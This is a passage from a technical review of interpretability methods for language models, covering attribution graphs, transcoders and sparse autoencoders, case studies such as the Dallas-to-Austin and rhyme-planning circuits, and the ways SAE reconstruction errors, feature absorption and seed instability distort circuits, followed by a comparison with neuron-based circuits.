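In a small graph, feature P connects to the output with weight 3 and feature Q with weight −1. Using absolute values, their shares of the output's input are 0.75 and 0.25. P gets half its input from a token and half from an error node, with weight 2 each, and Q gets all its input from the same token. The token's influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, although it has no direct edge to the output. The error node's influence is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

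The 0.625 is also this graph's replacement score, the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors. For one prompt in the 18-layer model, the score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for 80 per cent of the total influence, then the edges that account for 98 per cent of what remains. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and all but about one in 500 edges. A node's influence is summed over all its paths, so a feature that works through many weak routes is more likely to be kept than under the hierarchical attribution of Ge and colleagues. But because the algorithm uses absolute values, two large edges of opposite sign look influential even if they cancel each other out.

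Dozens or hundreds of nodes usually remain, and people group them by hand into "supernodes". When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features at "Digital" respond to that word in different cases and contexts. They are grouped together because only the word's first letter matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work. Until a method works reliably, the diagrams in published papers depend partly on a researcher's judgement about which differences between features to ignore.

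### Exact for the replacement, a hypothesis about the original

The local replacement model gives the right output because error terms correct every difference from the original model, but it may respond differently from the original when something changes. Suppose the original model computes a² and the transcoder computes 2a. At a = 3, the original gives 9, the transcoder gives 6, and the error term adds the missing 3. The edge from a is 6, which is exactly right for the replacement. If a rises to 4, the original gives 16, but the replacement gives 8 + 3 = 11 because the error term stays fixed.

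Without error terms or freezing, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model led to the same top token as the original model on half of the test prompts. Those prompts were moderately hard, since Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

They also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first in the original model. When they perturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged further with each layer, so short paths through a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

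To test a particular chain, researchers usually change a group of features, calculate how the MLP outputs would change over a range of layers, and fix those outputs at the new values. They then recompute the later layers, usually with attention patterns still frozen. If the graph shows that A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word, inhibiting A will lower B almost by construction, because the experiment uses the same weights that produced the edge between them. The responses of C and the word are more informative. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

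These experiments are fairly coarse. Setting features to zero often has too little effect on the output, so researchers set them to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. A successful test shows that the features can influence the answer in the predicted direction, but it doesn't show that the edge has the right size.

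### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph with a 30-million-feature CLT to find out.

In the graph, a group of Dallas features feeds a group of Texas features. Features for the word "capital" feed a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the Texas step, so the model seems to reason in two steps and use an association at the same time.

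Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before they intervened. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" mostly unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left Texas mostly unchanged. When they inhibited the "say a capital" group, the model continued with something other than a capital.

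They then tried to change the state by first running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This gave a matching graph, with groups for California and "say Sacramento". Back on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps to other places also worked, though places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

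Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, an open model with a CLT of 2.5 million features. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value:

| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | not in the top five | 0.303 |
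| San | not in the top five | 0.112 |

The swap is stronger evidence for an intermediate step than ablation is. Ablating the Texas features could make "Austin" less likely for many reasons, but it is hard to see why adding California features would produce California's capital unless later layers look up the capital of whatever state is represented. However, the multipliers are far outside the normal range, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model's ordinary answer depends on the Texas features and how much on the shortcut.

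### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

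The rabbit features also appeared in the graph for the earlier word "like", where they promoted features for comparisons. Suppressing them changed the middle of the line to fit the ending "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the second line end with the injected word 70 per cent of the time, and the model usually wrote a sentence that led up to it. Steering at other tokens of the carrot poem did not have this effect.

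That is good evidence that the model can choose a word early and write towards it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the CLT may lack features for some of the words.

### Does planning appear with scale?

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turned the poem example into a definition of planning with two conditions. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to produce a context in which the word fits (backward planning). Reading the future word from the activations is not enough to show planning, since a probe could predict the next numbers in the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 even if the model did no planning.

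Their main task requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because "accountant" comes next. Two similar tasks require choosing "is" or "are" before a number and "el" or "la" before a Spanish noun. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders with about 164,000 features per layer.

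All the models were good at choosing "a", which is much more common than "an", but the two smallest chose it even when "an" was correct. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models got some of the "an" cases right, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of them right. Working out the answer was not enough to get the grammar right, because some smaller models could do the subtraction in the "is/are" task and still wrote "there are 1 dog".

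In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph, features for "accountant" feed features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested features like those for "accountant" in all the models. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had been wrong. Amplifying random features did not help. The interventions hardly affected "a", which the model may choose by default.

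Most of the accountant features' influence on "an" seems to go through other features, as in the graph. Hanna and Ameisen tested the simpler explanation that the accountant features point slightly towards "an" in the vocabulary and raise its logit directly. When they amplified these features while holding all others fixed, the effect was much weaker and hurt about as often as it helped. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had the same kind of planning features, but far fewer were active when the models failed than when they succeeded.

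Unlike Haiku, the larger Qwen-3 models mostly began the second line of a poem without first selecting a specific rhyming word. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" made the model attend to the first line and retrieve the sound to rhyme with. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped that sound for another at the end of the first line, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60 per cent for the largest. This is forward planning, but there was little sign of backward planning, because the words in between did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

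In a few poems, the 14-billion-parameter model did have features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". Steering with such features on ordinary stories sometimes made the models write a phrase that suited the word, and larger models did so more often. The trend with scale is fairly convincing for "a/an" and "is/are" but tentative for anything longer. All the models come from one family, and Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features misses many of them.

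### What it takes to make a graph

Before 2025, few researchers outside Anthropic could make graphs like these. Hanna and colleagues describe circuit-tracer, an open-source library that computes a graph from a single prompt, without a counterfactual or dataset, and supports labelling and interventions. It works for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Gemma 2 2B needs a GPU with about 15 gigabytes of memory, which a free online notebook provides, and larger models need up to 40 gigabytes. Hanna and Ameisen report that a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

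The library doesn't train transcoders, so it is useful only for models that already have them. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides software for training CLTs. They trained one on Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models in current use, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. This took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Storing the activations for 300 million tokens would have taken about 20 terabytes. Compression cut this to about 4 terabytes, but rounding introduced a 12.5 per cent error in the activations. Their CLTs for GPT-2 and the Llama model reached replacement scores of about 0.8. Draye and colleagues still call CLTs expensive to train and analyse.

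### When the graph misses the point

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas and rabbit examples were chosen from that quarter.

Some graphs fail because error nodes dominate them. In one example, Haiku refused a malware request that the user had written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so nobody could trace where the features behind the refusal came from. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual text like this, which is also where an explanation of a refusal would be most useful.

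By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. You can't explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan without knowing that the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph doesn't show them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", where they are on.

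Frozen attention causes the most basic failure. In one example, the prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and later breaks off just after a second "Aunt", which Haiku follows with "Sally". The graph correctly shows a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but this is nearly useless because it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

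This restriction is still standard. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, treats attention patterns as constants, as does *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) in its work on language models.

### Tracing why a head attends where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is

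score = x_q · W x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the position that attends (the query side), x_k is the stream at the position it may attend to (the key side), and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If an SAE splits both vectors into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs, one feature from each side:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢ · W vⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

If a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3 and their interaction is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 to the attention score. With 100 active features on each side there are 10,000 such pairs, so researchers rank them by the size of their contribution and examine the largest.

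Researchers need to know which attention heads carried a given edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge can pass through a different head in each layer it crosses. If each layer has 12 heads and the edge can also skip attention, there are 13³ = 2,197 routes through three layers, not counting those through other token positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then crosses one attention layer, and its attention part is a sum over that layer's heads.

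For "Aunt Sally", the heads that copied the name attended to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because a feature there marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had moved the information about "Aunt" one token forward. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the attention computation of the important heads, between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads, and changed nothing else. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. They probably needed to change so many heads because of self-repair. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

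On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature at the option 1945. Suppressing the feature there and adding it at another option changed the model's answer. This fills the gap in the earlier graph but doesn't explain how the model computes the feature.

The extension loses some of the advantages of transcoders because its graphs use residual-stream SAEs. Attributions through the MLPs are gradients again and may hold only for the particular prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried sparse replacements for attention layers, but these accumulated errors from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. A score for one position doesn't fully explain an attention pattern, since the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of the others. A head may attend to "Sally" because something lowered the score of every other word, and the method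 doesn't show this automatically.

Other researchers have tried to make attention itself simpler to describe. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for small subspaces in which queries and keys must align for a head to attend strongly. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that most attention weights become zero. Over ten attribution graphs, 90 per cent of the attribution came from 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in ordinary GPT-2. However, the simpler graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may have moved the same information by different routes.

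## How do an SAE's errors and choices distort a circuit?

A circuit of features describes a model through a second network, the SAE or transcoder, which has its own flaws. It leaves out part of every activation, divides concepts in whatever way lowers its training loss, and usually activates only a few features at once. Two SAEs can therefore give different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model.

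### What the reconstruction leaves out

Nobody can label error nodes or trace them back any further, so if they carry much of the attribution, the circuit shows only part of how the model reached its answer. The replacement score counts only the paths that avoid errors entirely. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, weighting each node by its influence on the output. *Circuit Tracing* introduced this score, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also uses it.

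In the small graph from the previous section, feature P gets half of its input from an error node, while feature Q and the output get none from errors. With weights of 1 for the output, 0.75 for P and 0.25 for Q, completeness is (1 + 0.375 + 0.25)/2 = 0.81, while the replacement score is 0.625.

For their cross-layer transcoders, Draye and colleagues report completeness of about 0.95 alongside the replacement score of about 0.8. Small losses compound along a path, so if errors supply 5 per cent of the input at every step, only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81 per cent of the influence over four steps avoids them. The same transcoders leave 20 to 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, so the size of the error is a poor guide to its share of the influence.

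Better reconstruction doesn't always help, either. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several other organisations describe tests on GPT-2 in a 2025 overview of attribution-graph research. Adding a linear connection around each transcoder reduced the reconstruction error but generally didn't reduce the error nodes' share of the influence, possibly because the connection also passed on errors from earlier layers. Training the transcoders further to match the model's output improved the match, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

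The errors also contain information that the model uses. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split them into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a remainder, then added each part back to the reconstruction in Gemma 9B. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Marks and colleagues found that removing residual-stream errors damaged their subject-verb circuits. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues saw this damage too when they selected the circuits with RelP, so the dependence on error nodes is not specific to integrated gradients.

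### One concept, several features

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that track the first letter of a word. One SAE had separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm to someone reading the features, since both labels are accurate.

Feature splitting can distort a circuit. Suppose a single "starts with L" feature would have an effect of 0.16 on every prompt, and half the prompts use capitals. If the SAE splits it into uppercase and lowercase features, each has an average effect of 0.08, so a threshold of 0.1 excludes both from the circuit. If the researcher instead computes one graph per prompt, the uppercase and lowercase prompts go through different nodes, and one mechanism looks like two.

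The overview by Lindsey and colleagues gives a larger example. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition don't show the helix, only many "lookup table" features that each cover certain combinations of inputs. The graph may describe each sum accurately but miss the structure the sums share.

### How absorption hides a node

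Another SAE did have a feature that fired on most words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short", although the model can spell "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction pointed slightly towards "starts with S", and it fired about five times as strongly as the general feature normally would, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of the word. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part of its direction before ablating it, the effect disappeared.

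This is called feature absorption, and it results from the pressure to use few features. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the rest of what "short" means, both of length 1 and at right angles. Representing the activation s + w with these two features takes a coefficient of 1 for each, for a total of 2. A single feature of length 1 pointing along s + w needs one coefficient of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the single feature has a smaller sparsity penalty.

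Absorption happens whenever one feature implies another. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with four known features, and it recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one.

A circuit for spelling "short" would thus show a feature for the word connected directly to the letter, with no "starts with S" node between them. The model would appear to have memorised this one spelling, when it may use the same first-letter direction as it does for other words.

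Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

### Features near the cutoff

Take a TopK SAE with k = 2, and suppose that an intervention at an earlier layer raises feature C's score, the number that the TopK rule ranks, by 0.05:

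| Feature | Score before | Score after | Coefficient before | Coefficient after | Usual graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |

After the intervention, feature C replaces feature B among the active features. An ordinary attribution graph predicts no change, because it includes only the features that were active before the intervention. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) defines a feature's margin as the distance its score must move to change the selection. In this example, the margin is 0.02 for B and −0.02 for C.

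Such swaps are common. Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each covering two neighbouring layers. Setting a single feature to zero in the earlier layer changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in the coefficients. Reducing a feature by only a tenth changed which features were active in 19 to 25 per cent of cases.

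Li's margin graph adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including those of inactive features, and then selects the top k again. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is an exact prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. The remaining error comes from curvature in the model's layer between the two SAEs. The margin graph was slower than running that layer again, taking 10.3 milliseconds for 48 interventions on an A100 GPU, compared with 2.9 milliseconds.

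### Why better coefficients predicted the output worse

Li then wrote the predicted coefficients back into Pythia-70M on subject-verb agreement and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true change. The average error was 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change.

The reconstruction error is again part of the explanation. If B and C are perpendicular, swapping them moves the reconstruction by √(0.60² + 0.63²) = 0.87, even though the model's own activation may hardly have moved. Since the reconstruction and the error always add up to the activation, the error must then have changed by nearly as much in the opposite direction. Li's test kept the error at its old value, so nothing cancelled the jump. In the five public pairs, the typical change from features switching on or off was 1.25 to 1.72 times the whole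 change in the model's activation.

Much of a swap therefore changes how the SAE describes the activation without changing the activation itself. The usual graph was better for predicting the output in this test because it misses the swap, but the margin graph is better for predicting which features will be active.

ReLU SAEs have this problem much less because their cutoff is at zero. A score that rises from −0.01 to 0.04 produces a coefficient of 0.04 rather than jumping to 0.63. In the ReLU pair Li tested, zeroing a feature still moved some other feature across zero in 69 per cent of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5 per cent of the squared change. The usual graph's median error was 0.075.

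Four of the five TopK pairs came from versions of Pythia-70M, and the fifth came from Pythia-160M. The output test covered one task and one pair. We don't know how much margins matter in larger models.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

SAE training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and matched the features of the resulting SAEs one to one. They counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on an MLP of Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of them. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. ReLU SAEs shared more of their features than TopK SAEs did.

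Across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one. Some of these had very clear descriptions, such as country abbreviations in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so even a feature that is easy to interpret may not appear in another training run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none. The 75 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the models, SAE sizes and matching rules differ.

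Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Circuits keep the features with the largest effects, so this should help them, although the test used general text and not a particular behaviour. The unstable features also covered much the same subspace in every run. The SAEs seem to describe that subspace with different sets of features, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

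High agreement between runs can also be misleading if they all start from the same dictionary. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) raises this objection to archetypal SAEs, a variant that had looked very stable in a comparison where every run began with an identical dictionary. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the usual disagreement between runs to the SAE's separate encoder and decoder, and reports a training method that improves agreement for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

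### Carrying a graph to another seed

Li tested how this disagreement affects a graph by training SAEs with six different seeds on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. Li then expressed each feature of one SAE as a combination of a few features of another and converted the graph's connections accordingly. Measured by squared edge weights, the conversion recovered 85 per cent of the first SAE's graph when it could use all of the second SAE's features, but only 47 per cent when it could use just those active on the input.

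Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11 per cent. Matching features one to one worked much worse than using combinations of features. A researcher who looks for the "same" node in another SAE may therefore wrongly conclude that a connection has disappeared when it has spread over several nodes.

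### Identifiable SAEs

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs give nearly the same directions and coefficients, apart from order and sign. They prove that the same directions don't guarantee the same coefficients. For example, with v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (1, 1) equals both

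v₁ + v₂ and 0.25 v₁ + 1.25 v₃

Both versions are exact and use two features. The ambiguity nearly disappears if the reconstruction is accurate, the features the SAE uses together are close to perpendicular, and they occur in enough different combinations. Nelson and colleagues therefore made three changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed negative coefficients, added a penalty on overlap between features likely to be used together, and replaced the encoder with one that refines its answer in five steps. The table gives the overlap between the active features of two runs, where 1 means that both runs always use the same features:

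| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.487 | 0.631 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 |

The full method almost solves the problem on artificial data. On the language model, it reconstructs activations best but is less consistent between training runs than an ordinary TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Allowing negative coefficients is the most useful of the three changes so far.

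They also argue that if two SAEs reveal different candidate mechanisms, both cannot be correct. This is true if each circuit is meant to list the model's real parts. But if the two sets of features are different axes for the same subspace, both circuits could predict the same results of interventions.

### What survives a change of dictionary

Measured effects seem to change less than lists of features when a different SAE is used. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses SAE features to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. When the researchers changed the SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the effects on the model's predictions still had a correlation above 0.8 across SAEs. Measures of how many features the reasoning and answer shared agreed only moderately, and one was especially sensitive to how many features the SAE allowed to be active.

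A claim that information about grammatical number passes through a certain layer, or that removing a whole group of features changes the verb, has a fair chance of holding up with another SAE. Claims that researchers can check without any SAE are safer still, such as the one Kissane and colleagues checked about the word "and" in the IOI task. Claims about the number of nodes in a circuit or the exact role of each one are much less secure. A claim that the model skips a step, based only on the graph having no node for it, is the least secure, since the step may be in an error node, in a more specific feature or just below the cutoff.

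## Are learned features needed, or will the model's own neurons do?

An MLP's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons write to the residual stream. A circuit built from neurons therefore has no reconstruction error and needs no second network, whose features would vary with its training seed. SAEs and transcoders lack these advantages, so they are worth using only if neurons have a serious defect.

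### The case for learned features

Neurons were thought to be unsuitable because people couldn't interpret them. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 that supported this view. Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a rubric from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that used a language model to describe neurons found only about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Learned features have generally scored higher than neurons on such tests.

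Shone and Dunlap list two further objections to using neurons. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Work on circuits also favored learned features, since Marks and colleagues needed far fewer features than neurons to recover subject-verb agreement.

### What to count as a neuron

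Marks and colleagues counted every coordinate of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream as a neuron. Arora and colleagues instead counted the activations inside the MLP, before its last matrix (the down-projection) converts them into a vector of the same length as the residual stream. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model they studied, has 14,336 of these activations and 4,096 MLP output coordinates.

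If a neuron has an activation of 2 and its column of the down-projection is (0.5, −0.3, 0.4), it adds (1.0, −0.6, 0.8) to the output. A circuit of neurons can keep this contribution with one node, while a circuit of output coordinates needs all three coordinates, each of which also contains the contributions of every other neuron. Arora and colleagues suspect that training also favours neurons, because the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each activation separately and so encourages the model to align useful distinctions with single neurons. Nothing similar encourages it to align them with single output coordinates.

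On the agreement benchmark, when integrated gradients was used for attribution, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP, which treats nonlinear operations as fixed in the backward pass, closed that gap, and about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped SAEs trained on MLP outputs only slightly and those trained on the residual stream not at all. Much of the SAEs' apparent advantage therefore came from the choice of activations and attribution method. Neurons also gave the smaller circuits when Arora and colleagues selected them without counterfactual prompts.

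The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, because these tests ablate MLP neurons and leave the attention heads running. The edges were also much less sparse than the nodes. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges, far more than anyone could read, to reach a faithfulness above 80 per cent.

### The capital circuit, in neurons

Lindsey and colleagues had used learned features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. To see whether neurons could also reproduce a readable circuit, Arora and colleagues gave 50 similar questions to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

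Neurons in Llama and most other recent models are gated. Each one computes two numbers from the residual stream, g and u, and its activation is SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU is a smoothed ReLU. If g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u = 2 and about −5.7 when u = −2. The negative activation pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. Researchers therefore describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and some call them its two poles.

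For the Dallas question, attribution selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into groups for "capital", "state", Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups in Haiku, although some of the labels fit their neurons only loosely. The Dallas group consists of one neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

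Arora and colleagues then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. One neuron in the "say a capital" group, described as the word "is" when it refers to state capitals, had a surprisingly large effect. Changing its activation alone made the model answer most of the dataset's questions with the state instead of the capital.

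Two different models, studied with two different kinds of unit, gave strikingly similar diagrams. But the 23 neurons are fewer than a tenth of those that attribution selected, and a person chose them partly because their descriptions made sense. The steering results show that the groups can influence the answer, but they don't show that these neurons would be enough to produce it.

### Three claims about neurons

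Three claims about neurons can each be true without the others: that they are sparse (few of them matter at a time), that they are nameable (a short description predicts what they do), and that circuits made of them are faithful. For instance, a few hundred neurons might account for a behaviour even though nobody can describe them. The capital circuit may therefore be evidence for one of these claims without being evidence for the others.

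The agreement results support sparsity and faithfulness for one grammatical choice, but they don't show that the 200 neurons are nameable. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, doesn't show this for its neurons either. It applied attribution patching to the neurons of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, it replaced the activations of the top 0.1 per cent of neurons with counterfactual values. Accuracy on other tasks of the same kind fell by 25.9 per cent on average, compared with 2.5 per cent on tasks of a different kind. So a very small share of neurons can be necessary for a behaviour even in large models, though this test doesn't show that the same neurons are sufficient.

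### How many neurons does a model use?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested sparsity on ordinary text. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts left 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer and raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

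inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that this was a single model and repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold. The share fell and the number rose in all four families of dense models, which have no router:

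| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. A typical transcoder has dozens of active features per layer, or at most a few hundred.

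The 7.8 per cent that Tigges and colleagues kept is also a favourable figure for their own model, because they left its shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12 per cent if all of them were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens.

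These results are consistent with the small circuits found for particular tasks. Predicting ordinary text uses neurons for spelling, grammar, topic and much else at once, whereas the agreement metric tracks only the choice between two forms of a verb, and mean ablation preserves whatever the test sentences have in common. The scaling test is also slightly stricter for large models, because their loss starts lower. A 2.9 per cent rise allows 0.087 of extra loss from a starting loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 from 2.0. Even so, a complete account of what a large model does on one token would involve far too many neurons to read, and the number would increase with model size.

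### Can people name them?

Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, is the most optimistic about naming what neurons do. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B led Cammarata to estimate that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones, while 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These figures depend on how similar two jobs must be to count as one, and on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but it also responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

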